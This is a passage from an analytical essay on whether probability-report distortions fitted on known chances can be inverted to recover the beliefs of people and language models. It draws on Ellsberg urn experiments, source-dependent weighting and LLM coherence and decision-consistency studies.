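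Dixon would use a map only in the range of cases where someone has validated it, and would otherwise abstain, gather more evidence or ask for human review. A map fitted on dice can't be validated for elections, because an election has no exact probability to check it against. To apply the map anyway, the reporting view assumes that the habit is the same in both places. The human evidence moderately supports that assumption for the direction of the distortion, but gives little support for its size.

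## The view that the distortion depends on the kind of uncertainty

Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person can win a prize by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. Most people are as happy to bet on red as on black, whichever urn they use, but they prefer the urn with known contents. Daniel Ellsberg described this preference in 1961, and it is hard to explain if one curve distorts every probability.

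The two-stage model gives an event E the decision weight w(P(E)), with the same w for all events. Someone who is indifferent between red and black in the unknown urn must think them equally likely, so each has a probability of 0.50. The same is true of the known urn. All four bets then have the weight w(0.50), whatever the shape of w, and the person should be indifferent between the urns. A preference for the known urn could be fitted with a single w by lowering the probabilities for the unknown urn, say to 0.40 for each colour, but these would add up to 0.80 even though one of the two colours is certain to come up. The source view instead keeps the probabilities at 0.50 and lets w differ between the urns.

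Fox and Tversky found a similar preference without using urns. According to *Experimental Evidence Of Source Preference Home Bias Explained By Familiarity Not Ambiguity* (2023), students at Berkeley preferred a bet on San Francisco's temperature with a less than even chance to a bet on Istanbul's with a better than even chance. Using the same curve for both bets to infer the students' beliefs would put the two probabilities in the wrong order.

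### A separate curve for each source

Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2011), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, turned this idea into a method of measurement. They describe a person's bets with a utility function for money, a set of probabilities for each source, and a source function w_S, which converts the probabilities from source S into decision weights. The weight of an event E from that source is

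W(E) = w_S(P(E))

The experimenter infers the probabilities from choices between bets on the same source, so participants never have to state a probability. For the temperature in Paris on a given day, for example, the experimenter finds the temperature at which a participant is equally willing to bet on a warmer or a colder day. The same w_S applies to both bets because they concern the same source, so equal willingness means equal probability, and each half of the temperature range has a probability of one half. Splitting the halves in the same way gives events with probabilities of one quarter and one eighth. The experimenter then finds the sure payment that the participant values as much as a bet on each event, and works out w_S from these payments.

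The method assumes that, within a single source of uncertainty, willingness to bet on an event depends only on its probability. Abdellaoui and colleagues checked this, for instance by comparing bets on different events that should have had the same probability.

Their first experiment had 67 students and two urns of eight balls. The known urn had one ball of each of eight colours. In the unknown urn, some colours could be missing and others appear several times. Participants chose between sure payments and bets that paid €25 if the ball had one of a given set of colours. With seven winning colours out of eight, the median decision weight was 0.94 for the known urn and 0.82 for the unknown one. With one winning colour, it was 0.19 for both. The weights for the two urns differed significantly only when more than half the colours won, so a general dislike of unknown chances can't be the whole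 explanation. Participants also responded less to changes in probability for the unknown urn. Abdellaoui and colleagues call this likelihood insensitivity and measure it separately from pessimism, which lowers the weights across the whole range.

The second experiment asked 62 students about the French stock index, the temperature in Paris and the temperature in a remote country, on a day about three months ahead. Half of them had a chance of being paid up to €1,000 according to one of their choices. In this paid group, the weights for known chances were higher than those for foreign temperature at every probability tested. They were also higher than those for Paris temperature and the stock index, but consistently so only above 0.50. The probabilities participants gave for Paris temperature closely followed records going back to 1900. For the stock index, they expected large changes more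 often than such changes occurred.

### A belief of 0.50 that comes back as 0.10

Subject 2, a member of the paid group, thought about the questions so carefully that his interview took almost two hours. His curves have the form w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α), with α = 0.47 and β = 1.06 for known chances and α = 0.21 and β = 1.68 for foreign temperature. At a probability of 0.50, the formula gives weights of 0.41 and 0.21. He was therefore about half as willing to bet on an even chance when it concerned foreign temperature as when the chance was known.

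Suppose an experimenter has measured only the curve for known chances and uses it to infer the subject's belief about the temperature. The weight of 0.21 has a negative logarithm of 1.56. Dividing by 1.06 and raising the result to the power 1/0.47 gives 2.26, so the inferred probability is exp(−2.26), or 0.10. The same calculation for all four sources gives the following results.

| Source | Subject 2's weight at a probability of 0.50 | Belief inferred from the known-chance curve |
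|---|---|---|
| Known chances | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Paris temperature | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| French stock index | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Foreign temperature | 0.21 | 0.10 |

He chose as if the probability were 0.50 in every row. The error for foreign temperature is also easy to detect. He was equally willing to bet on either half of the range, so the known-chance curve would give a warmer day and a colder day a probability of 0.10 each.

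Subject 2 is an extreme case. Straight lines fitted to the paid group's average weights give an even chance a weight of 0.56 when the chance is known and 0.47 when the event concerns foreign temperature. Using the known-chance line to convert a weight of 0.47 back into a belief gives 0.38 instead of 0.5, a much smaller error than Subject 2's.

People who were more pessimistic than others about known chances were also more pessimistic about the other three sources, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.86. For insensitivity, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. The known-chance curve was therefore useful for predicting how a person compared with other people. It was less useful for estimating the size of that person's distortion on a new source, which inversion requires.

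### When people state the probabilities themselves

Michael Kilka and Martin Weber tested the two-stage model in 2001 with investment decisions and found that a single w could not connect people's probability judgments to their bets on every source. They used the participants' own judgments, which are the model's starting point, whereas the probabilities above come from choices. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Learning under ambiguity*, cite Kilka and Weber's results as evidence that people are less sensitive to likelihood when a source is less familiar, and less pessimistic when they know more about it.

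One can therefore keep the two-stage model by letting w depend on the source, but then one can no longer infer the w for stock prices from dice. Familiarity can change w, and *Measuring natural source dependence* also lists perceived expertise, emotions, and whether the uncertainty is due to chance or to missing knowledge.

### How far natural events differ from urns

Ellsberg's urn may exaggerate the problem because the experimenter creates the uncertainty by hiding the contents. In *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored*, Li, Müller and colleagues (2018) compared the urn with two less artificial sources of uncertainty. They measured each event's matching probability, which is the known chance that a person finds equally attractive to bet on. A perfect dice correction would return this number.

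The 66 participants bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with up to ten colours in unknown proportions. They also bet on which of ten Indian districts a child in a charity's education programme lived in, and imagined choosing a treatment for a disease that any one of ten viruses could have caused. They had no reason to think any colour, district or virus more likely than another, so a person neutral towards ambiguity would treat a bet on nine of the ten as a 0.90 chance. The table gives the median matching probabilities, calculated from Li and colleagues' figures.

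| Probability of winning | Urn with hidden contents | Districts | Viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.345 | 0.185 | 0.105 |
| 0.50 | 0.465 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.705 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.695 | 0.905 |

For the urn, the median is almost the same at probabilities of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, so a researcher inferring beliefs from it could hardly tell a 0.50 chance from a 0.90 chance. For the viruses, the median participant was neutral, and the remaining half-point comes from how the experiment scored the switch between two options.

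The medians leave out a good deal of variation, however. Li and colleagues also fitted curves to all participants together. For one family of curves, the linear-in-log-odds map, the slope was 0.15 for the urn, 0.35 for the districts and 0.55 for the viruses. A slope of 1 would mean that the source had the same distortion as known chances, and even the viruses were far from that on this measure.

The virus question also differed from the basic urn in being hypothetical and in offering years of life instead of money. But the urn results hardly changed when the prize was a shorter wait for a payment, or when that wait was hypothetical, so the source of uncertainty is the more likely explanation. Participants' insensitivity on the urn also had almost no correlation with their insensitivity on the viruses (0.06).

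Forecasts are about natural events, where correcting for a distortion measured on known chances seems to cause less error than Ellsberg's urn suggests. The paid bets on foreign temperature show that the error can still be substantial, though, and it has to be measured for each source of uncertainty.

### Correcting beliefs from inside the source

Baillon and colleagues' study of new share offerings shows that one can do this without known chances. They asked 64 finance students to price options on companies that had just joined the New York Stock Exchange. Each option paid €20 if the share price moved in a specified way on its 21st trading day. One type paid if the price rose by more than 0.5%, a second if it stayed within 0.5%, a third if it fell by more than 0.5%, and a fourth in either of the first two cases. Participants saw no past returns for some shares, a week of returns for others,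 and about a month for the rest.

The correction assumes that decision weights follow a straight line between the extremes:

W(E) = (a − b)/2 + (1 − a) · P(E)

where a measures insensitivity and b pessimism. If a person's probabilities add up to 1, the weights of an event and its complement add up to 1 − b, which reveals b. The weights of two separate events exceed the weight of their combination by (a − b)/2, which then reveals a. With both numbers, solving the equation for P(E) is simple.

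For example, the median prices for shares with no history were €8.50 for a rise, €7.50 for little change, €7.50 for a fall, and €12.50 for the combination of a rise and little change. If we ignore the curvature of utility, which was slight, dividing by €20 gives weights of 0.425, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.625. The weights of the combination and a fall add up to 1, so b = 0. The weights of a rise and little change add up to 0.80, which is 0.175 more than the weight of the combination, so a = 0.35. The corrected probabilities are about 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. Without the correction, the three probabilities would have added up to 1.175.

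Baillon and colleagues compared their estimates with the actual price changes of 328 such shares. With a month of data, the corrected beliefs were close to the observed frequencies, although participants still slightly overestimated the chance of large changes in both directions. The published version, *The effect of learning on ambiguity attitudes* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2018), also reports good calibration.

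The source view predicts this result, but the test was not very demanding. All the estimated probabilities lay between 0.27 and 0.39, so the test provides little evidence about the ends of the scale, where corrections are largest. The match with market data is also only indirect evidence of what the participants believed.

Measuring each source of uncertainty once may not be enough. Median insensitivity fell from 0.32 with no information to 0.19 after a month of returns, while pessimism hardly changed. The events were of the same kind throughout, and only the participants' knowledge of them differed. A correction for forecasts about new companies may therefore go out of date as the forecaster learns more about them.

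### Whether bets tell us about plain reports

One objection is that a decision weight is not a stated probability. If asked for the chance of drawing red from Ellsberg's unknown urn, many people would presumably say 50%, yet they could still prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions. Subject 2 might also have said 50% for his median foreign temperature. In that case his report was not distorted, and his reluctance to bet is irrelevant to how people turn beliefs into reports.

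I think this reply works against part of the evidence.

Pessimism concerns outcomes a person wants, so it has no clear role when nothing depends on the answer. In the second experiment of Abdellaoui and colleagues, students who made hypothetical choices showed no significant differences between sources of uncertainty, although their answers were also noisier.

The reply is weaker against insensitivity, which Li and colleagues interpret as a limit on how well people understand likelihoods. Such a limit could push stated probabilities towards the middle as easily as it distorts bets, and Enke and Graeber's finding that doubt pulls stated beliefs towards the middle suggests that it does. Supporters of the reporting view also cannot dismiss bets altogether, because Offerman and colleagues designed their dice correction for reports that were themselves bets.

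The human results are therefore strong evidence against applying a known-chance curve to bets on other sources of uncertainty. They also give some reason to expect the slope to vary in unpaid reports, but they don't show by how much.

### Words of uncertainty and Ellsberg's urns in language models

Tests on language models have also mostly used choices. In *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries with numerical chances and sampled each choice 256 times. They then fitted prospect theory to the choices, with one parameter each for utility curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting. The weighting curve had the usual human shape for five models, but for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-5-mini the fitted exponent was far above 1, which bends the curve the other way.

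The researchers next replaced one of the numbers with a word. A model had to choose between, say, a 45% chance of $100 and a "likely" chance of $100. They varied the percentage to find the point at which the model chose each option half the time, which is a matching probability like those of Li and colleagues. For "likely" it was 65% in Qwen2.5-32B, 46% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the 80% that people typically assign to the word. Gemini's matching probability for "somewhat likely" was only 5%.

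Gemini probably doesn't interpret "somewhat likely" as 5%. It may avoid options without a number, much as people avoid betting on an urn with unknown contents. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a matching probability reflects both how the model interprets the phrase and how it treats vague options.

Finally, Wang and colleagues put pairs of words into the original lotteries and fitted the parameters again, using the probabilities they had just measured for the words. If those probabilities captured the whole effect of the wording, the parameters should have stayed roughly the same. The curvature of utility was fairly stable in most models, but loss aversion and probability weighting changed considerably, especially in the smaller models. As the source view would predict, a curve fitted on numerical chances did not describe the same model's choices when the chances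 were verbal.

However, the evidence is weaker than it looks because prospect theory described the choices poorly. Two of the seven models failed both of the researchers' tests of fit even with numerical chances. When the theory fits badly, its estimated parameters can shift for reasons unrelated to the source of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues also told the open models to answer without reasoning and forbade the other two to calculate expected values, so the results may not apply to a model that works through a problem. The results may also not apply to gaps in knowledge about the world, because the study created uncertainty with vague words.

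*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested Ellsberg's choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, a far stronger preference than people typically show. The preference weakened when the researchers used one of their two methods to steer two small models towards sadness, although the description of the urns gave no new information about the chances.

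These choices count against the argument that a language model, having nothing to gain or lose, would be neutral about unknown chances. The models avoided the unknown urn anyway, perhaps because they had learned the pattern from human writing. But a choice rate near 100% doesn't show how strong the preference is. A model that treats the unknown urn as a 0.49 chance and one that treats it as a 0.20 chance would both choose the known urn every time. Varying the number of red balls in the known urn until each model switches would distinguish the two.

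Asking each model for the probability of red in each urn would make the experiment more informative still. A model that stated 0.50 for both, but switched only when the known urn had 15 red balls out of 50, would be betting as if the probability for the other urn were 0.30.

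## The view that no single belief stands behind the report

On the source view, a model that states a 0.50 chance for the unknown urn but bets as if the chance were 0.30 believes the chance is 0.50, and not knowing the urn's contents distorts its bet. A sceptic can reply that we have no more reason to call one number the belief than the other. The model learned to continue text, and a question about a probability is a different text from an offer of a bet, so the two responses may not come from a single belief.

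Inverting a reporting map assumes that a single stable belief lies behind the report. Suppose a model answers three equivalent requests about one event with 0.60, 0.75 and 0.82. Inverting a map with a slope of 0.7 turns these answers into 0.64, 0.83 and 0.90, so the model now has three "beliefs" about the event that are further apart than its answers were. On the log-odds scale, any slope below 1 widens the gaps between answers, because inversion divides them by the slope.

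People's answers vary too, so a model's answers don't have to agree perfectly, but they should be consistent enough for one number to explain them. Three tests can check this. A belief should obey the rules of probability, predict what the model chooses, and stay the same under equivalent wording.

### Obeying the rules of probability

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 a list of 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England on a random day in 2025. They asked for six probabilities per pair and combined them into sums that must equal zero, for example

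P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's. A sum with as many plus terms as minus terms was close to zero, and the error grew with each extra plus term. The larger models did better, but none was fully coherent.

This looks bad for the idea of a belief, yet the explanation that Zhu and Griffiths prefer has a coherent probability behind the incoherent answers. In the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment, the reporter draws N imaginary cases from a hidden probability θ and combines them with a prior of strength β centred on 0.50. The average report is then

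N/(N + 2β) · θ + β/(N + 2β)

With N = 10 and β = 1, hidden probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.70 are reported as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.67. The hidden probabilities satisfy the equation above, but the reports miss it by 0.08. Enke and Graeber's model has the same pull towards the middle, with λ = N/(N + 2β), and inverting it would make the reports coherent. Zhu and Griffiths conjecture the link to language models, and a rival account based on noise fits their data about as well.

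If the conjecture is right, the sum above differs from zero by (1 − λ)/2 whatever the events are, so a researcher can estimate λ from open questions alone and compare it with the λ from dice. A large difference would be a reason not to apply the dice map to open questions.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, the decision model in Porcedda's study, against a longer list of rules. They used 160 items for which exactly one of three labels is right, such as whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it was right, whether it was not right, and whether one of the other two was right. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and recorded both its verbalized probabilities and its token probabilities for "yes" and "no". The table covers the 480 pairs of a statement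 and its negation.

| | Jev | Qwen, verbalized | Qwen, token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the two probabilities from a sum of 1 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.293 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 47 | 4 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 10 | 196 |

Jev was the most coherent of the three, but its violations were about five times as large as random variation between repeated requests would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

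A fixed map from belief to report can explain some of this. Since one label in three is right, coherent answers must average 0.333 for "the label is X" and 0.667 for its opposite. Jev averaged 0.380 for "the label is X" and about 0.624 for "the label is either Y or Z". A pull towards the middle with a λ of about 0.73 would produce both figures. But Jev averaged about 0.674 for "the label is not X", which is the same event as "either Y or Z", and no single map can turn one belief into two different reports. On individual items, the two wordings of the opposite differed by 0.060, compared with 0.012 between repeats of the same request. Jev's errors therefore look partly like a reporting habit and partly like an effect of wording.

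The best evidence on forecasts comes from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026). A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and one exists against a forecaster exactly when the forecasts are incoherent. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges for a stock's return, but 0.8167 to the two ranges together. Buying a third of a unit of each separate bet and selling a third of a unit of the combined bet earns 0.011 for certain. The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked is also the size of the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a change is the most that any one probability moves.

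Across 15 models and 100 combinations of stock and date, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Each question went to a fresh session, so the models could not use earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. In its own tests, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also distinguishes coherence within one chat from coherence across separate chats, which is a stronger requirement.

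GPT-OSS-120B's result supports the idea that a belief stands behind the report, but it complicates recovering that belief by inverting the reporting map. Suppose a model states 0.30 for each of two non-overlapping ranges and 0.60 for the two together, which is coherent. Inverting a map with a slope of 0.7 gives 0.23, 0.23 and 0.64, which is incoherent because the first two no longer add up to the third. With three or more possible outcomes, beliefs and reports can both be coherent in every case only if the map is the straight diagonal, where reports equal beliefs. Coherent forecasts are therefore evidence that there is little to correct, unless the underlying beliefs are incoherent.

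Coherence is also easy to achieve. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. They leave open whether the responses they tested correspond to beliefs at all.

### Predicting the model's choices

Suppose a model states a 0.30 chance of heart disease for each of 200 patients. In a separate conversation about each patient, it diagnoses the disease in 100 of them and rules it out in the other 100. If 0.30 reflects all the information the model has about these patients, its diagnoses can't separate the sick from the healthy, and about 30 patients in each group should have the disease. If instead 45 of the diagnosed patients and only 15 of the others have it, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability left out.

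*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this criterion. Once we know the model's stated belief P, also knowing its action a should not improve our prediction of the outcome θ, which is written a ⊥ θ | P. The experimenter does not need to know the model's goals, because the criterion applies however the model weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms. The paper measures a violation by how much knowing the action reduces the squared error of a prediction. In the example, predicting 0.30 for everyone has an error of 0.21. Predicting 0.45 for one group and 0.15 for the other reduces the error by 11%, to 0.1875.

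The stated 0.30 is perfectly calibrated here, since 60 of the 200 patients have the disease. Inversion cannot recover the missing information, because the map returns the same number for all 200 patients. Similarly, recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the violations in Yamin and colleagues' data.

They also require the action to follow the belief, so that a higher stated probability of disease shifts choices towards actions that are better when the disease is present. They tested both requirements on four medical tasks, in which a model could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer.

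| Model | Average reduction in error from knowing the action | Tasks, out of 4, where choices clearly followed the stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 |

A statistical test found some extra information in the actions for every model on every task. The amount was small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and the uncertainty ranges for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning include zero. Llama 4 Scout did much worse, and on one task its choices moved against its stated beliefs. Results also varied by task, with an average reduction of 16% for heart disease and 2% for childhood fever.

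A model can violate the independence condition and still have a single belief. Yamin and colleagues elicited beliefs and actions in separate conversations, so if a stated probability is a belief plus random noise, the action gives a second reading of the same belief and will add information beyond the stated probability. Passing the test wouldn't prove much either, because a model that reports and acts entirely at random satisfies the independence condition, and a sufficiently capable deceiver could satisfy both conditions.

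A model may also have a belief and use it badly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often stated their uncertainty accurately but acted as if errors carried almost no penalty, even when the penalty was severe. This is a serious fault in a decision-maker, but it could arise entirely in the step from belief to action.

### Staying the same under equivalent wording

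Porcedda's renderings showed that Jev's answers change when only the presentation of a problem changes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) helps show where this effect arises in language models. Rewording the prompt for the answer left verbalized confidence very stable, with a robustness score of 0.986. Changes to the request for confidence, such as asking for "certainty" instead of "probability" or for a number out of 10 instead of a percentage, lowered the score to 0.913.

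This is fairly encouraging for the reporting view. If stated confidence changes mainly when the request for it changes, the instability may come from the reporting, and a researcher can use the same request for dice and forecasts.

Other changes are harder to control. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a chat model reports less confidence in an answer when the prompt attributes it to the user than when the model gave it. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt could make forecasts ten times as incoherent. Open questions usually include more incidental detail than dice questions, so a map built from short, clean dice prompts may miss much of this variation.

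### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder offer the best reply to the sceptic. Their method allows each answer to be a noisy reading of a hidden belief. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They inferred the hidden belief from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also inferred it from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

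For the most capable models, the hidden number usually put two cases with different answers in the right order, with success rates between 0.80 and 0.95. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other answers. When Smolin and Wilder applied a version of Yamin and colleagues' criterion to the hidden number, the remaining violation was below 5% for highly capable models. Noise in single reports may therefore explain much of the failure in the medical tasks.

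These results concern how well the hidden number ranks cases and predicts answers, which would be much the same if every report were distorted by the same smooth curve. Smolin and Wilder's work on decision thresholds is more informative about the curve itself. They present the same decision to a model in three ways. The model is told to act if the probability is at least 20%, told that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or told to act if it would accept a bet that gains four points when the event occurs and loses one when it doesn't. In all three versions, it should act when the probability is above 0.20. A model that acts on its belief but reports it through a map with a slope of 0.7 should start acting at a stated probability of about 0.27.

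Of the three models illustrated, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, switched between acting and not acting closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models switched further from them, and often needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was framed as a bet. For those models, a single map cannot convert stated probabilities into the numbers they act on, because those numbers depend on the framing. A single map may suffice for GPT-5.6 Terra, but it seems to leave the stated probabilities nearly unchanged, at least for thresholds between 5% and 33%.

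Even a coherent belief may not belong to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for repeated probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning the model had just written. A person who thinks a problem through twice may also reach two conclusions, though a sceptic could call the variation instability. For inversion, this variation means that a corrected number describes one run of the model, which may hold a different belief in another run.

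### Changing confidence from the inside

Confidence can predict a model's choices without causing them, so Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tried to change the confidence directly in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with the option of abstaining. They measured how its internal activity differed between 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 where it did so only weakly, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of these without any intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

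The intervention clearly works, but it may not act on confidence alone. The added activity was derived by contrasting questions with a large gap between answering and abstaining with questions where the gap was small, so it may partly reflect a readiness to answer. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of the abstention option. I would not rely much on the percentage, because that probability largely determines whether the model abstains.

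Kumaran and colleagues' evidence from before the intervention is more informative about inversion. They measured confidence before abstention was an option, once from token probabilities and once by asking for a verbal rating. In Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen 80B, each measure helped predict later abstention even after they accounted for the other. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that they could even diverge within a conversation. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both are partial readings of a richer internal signal. If so, these models do use something like confidence, but correcting the verbal rating alone cannot recover all of it.

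### Training a model to act on its own number

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) studies six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In one case, a model estimates the chance that a student will drop out and decides whether to offer support. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for missing a dropout, so offering support is right whenever the probability is at least 100/1,100, or 0.091.

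When the models were asked for a short answer without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. The probability also shifted when the prompt mentioned the costs of being wrong, by 0.16 to 0.24 after allowing for random variation, even though the evidence about the student was the same. A belief about whether a student will drop out should not depend on those costs, so the stated probability is a poor candidate for one.

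The researchers then trained each model to repeat the probability it had given before seeing any costs and choose the action that probability implied. Training on short answers cut the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. After training on written-out reasoning, three of the larger models chose the wrong action on fewer than 2% of decisions in familiar formats. Much of the improvement carried over to new subjects, but unfamiliar ways of describing the costs remained difficult, and some models with reasoning training did worse on these than before the training.

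So training can make a model more coherent, but it does this by targeting the model's own stated probability, distortions included, and does not uncover a belief that was there all along. Suppose a model states 0.24 where the map fitted to its dice answers implies a belief of one in six. After successful training, the model acts on 0.24. If belief means the probability that guides choices, the model's belief is now 0.24, and using the old map to convert 0.24 back to one in six would make the estimate of that belief less accurate.

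### Which models have a belief to recover

The sceptical view is strongest for small and weak models. The untrained Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models act against the numbers they give when they answer without reasoning, and Llama 4 Scout's stated probabilities leave out much of what its decisions reveal. Gemma 3 27B is a middle case. It has a confidence signal that affects its behaviour, but a single report captures only part of that signal. For GPT-5.6 Terra, and to a lesser degree GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, one number accounts for enough of the behaviour that calling it a belief seems reasonable.

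Inversion would be most useful for a model whose answers share one hidden number and whose reports distort it considerably. GPT-5.6 Terra gives the best evidence of a single belief, but its decisions suggest that its stated probabilities are already close to that belief. The weak models have larger distortions, but their answers give less reason to think that one belief lies behind them. Jev's Choice format may meet both conditions on problems with exact answers, but the studies of choice and framing have not yet found a clear example among language models.

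## What must hold for the inverted map to return a belief

Even if a model holds one belief about each question and a smooth reporting map distorts it, inverting a map fitted on dice can return a number other than that belief. Five conditions must hold for the inversion to recover the belief, and a good fit to the dice answers is not enough to show that they hold.

### The slopes must match

Call the reporting slope g_d on dice and g_o on open questions, and leave both constants at zero for now. A belief b about a forecast produces a report with log-odds of g_o · logit(b). The researcher knows only the dice slope and divides by that, so the estimated belief b̂ satisfies

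logit(b̂) = (g_o / g_d) · logit(b)

The estimate is right only if the two slopes are equal. Suppose g_d = 0.7 and g_o = 1.3, so that the model shifts its dice answers towards 0.5 but its forecasts away from it. A belief of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85. Multiplying by 1.3 gives log-odds of 1.10, so the model states a probability of 0.75. The inverted map divides 1.10 by 0.7, which gives 1.57, or a probability of 0.83. The correction has increased the error from 0.05 to 0.13.

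On the log-odds scale, the relative error is |g_o − 1| before the correction and |g_o/g_d − 1| after it. The correction therefore helps only if

|g_o/g_d − 1| < |g_o − 1|

When g_d is below 1, this means g_o must be below 2g_d/(1 + g_d). For g_d = 0.7, the limit is about 0.82. The table shows what happens to a belief of 0.70.

| Slope on open questions (g_o) | Stated probability | After inverting the dice map |
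|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

If the model compresses its forecasts more than its dice answers, the correction stops short of the belief but still improves on the raw number. If it compresses them much less, or not at all, the correction makes the number worse. The human data on bets mostly point to the first case. The slopes that Li, Müller and colleagues fitted to their three sources of uncertainty are in effect estimates of g_o/g_d, and all three were well below 1.

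However, slopes can also fall on opposite sides of 1. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* (Zhang, Ren and Maloney, 2020) describes earlier work in which the same people chose between ordinary lotteries and did a mathematically equivalent task based on movement. Their curves were compressed for the lotteries but tended to be exaggerated for the movements. In the paper's own experiment, about a tenth of the 75 participants had exaggerated curves, while most had compressed ones. Correcting with a curve averaged over several people, or several models, would therefore move some of their estimates in the wrong direction.

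The constants must match too. If both slopes are 0.7 but the model adds 0.3 to the log-odds of its forecasts and nothing to its dice answers, it states a belief of 0.50 as 0.57, and inverting the dice map returns 0.61 instead of 0.50.

A researcher can measure g_d, but measuring g_o directly would require knowing the beliefs that inversion is supposed to find. Outcomes don't reveal those beliefs, because a recalibration slope reflects errors in the beliefs as well as g_o, and forecasts without outcomes cannot even guarantee calibration. Choices are better evidence. If a model acts on its beliefs, a researcher can estimate g_o by comparing the model's stated probabilities with its decision thresholds, as Smolin and Wilder did.

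### The model must believe the correct chances

The dice procedure uses the true chance in place of the model's belief. Suppose the model's reasoning about the dice leaves its beliefs too close to 50%, at 0.8 times the correct log-odds, and it then reports those beliefs with a slope of 0.7. The researcher sees a single slope of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and cannot separate the two factors. If the model has a belief of 0.90 about a forecast, it states 0.82, and dividing the log-odds of that answer by 0.56 gives a probability of 0.94. The inversion has corrected for the reasoning error as well as the reporting distortion. The result is therefore not the model's belief, though it may be a better forecast if the model makes the same error when reasoning about forecasts.

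Even a task that shows every chance can produce such errors. In *Probabilistic Inference* (Boos, Seer and colleagues, 2016), 16 psychology students saw ten urns. In one version, three urns each held seven blue balls and three red ones, and the other seven each held three blue and seven red. A computer picked an urn out of sight and drew four balls from it, replacing each one, and the students said which kind of urn was more likely. If three of the four balls are blue, the chance that the urn is of the rarer kind is 0.70. Someone who forgets that this kind is rarer will put the chance at 0.84.

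On the log-odds scale, that mistake adds 0.85 whichever balls are drawn. A researcher who assumed that such a person knew the right answer would fit a slope of 1 and a constant of 0.85, and would then wrongly adjust an honest forecast of 0.50 to 0.30. Boos and colleagues found that neither Bayes' rule nor complete neglect of the urns' rarity adequately described the students' answers. Models with a linear-in-log-odds distortion did better, but the fitted parameters varied a good deal between students and between versions of the task.

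The same problem arises with language models. Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, gives an example from simulated financial markets, where the possible states are favourable, weakening and severe stress. Given strong earnings, tight credit spreads, normal funding, expanding activity and elevated volatility, GPT-4.1-mini put a probability of 0.974 on the code for "weakening" and 0.026 on "favourable". The exact probability of "favourable" was 0.941, and the calibration map raised the model's 0.026 to 0.805.

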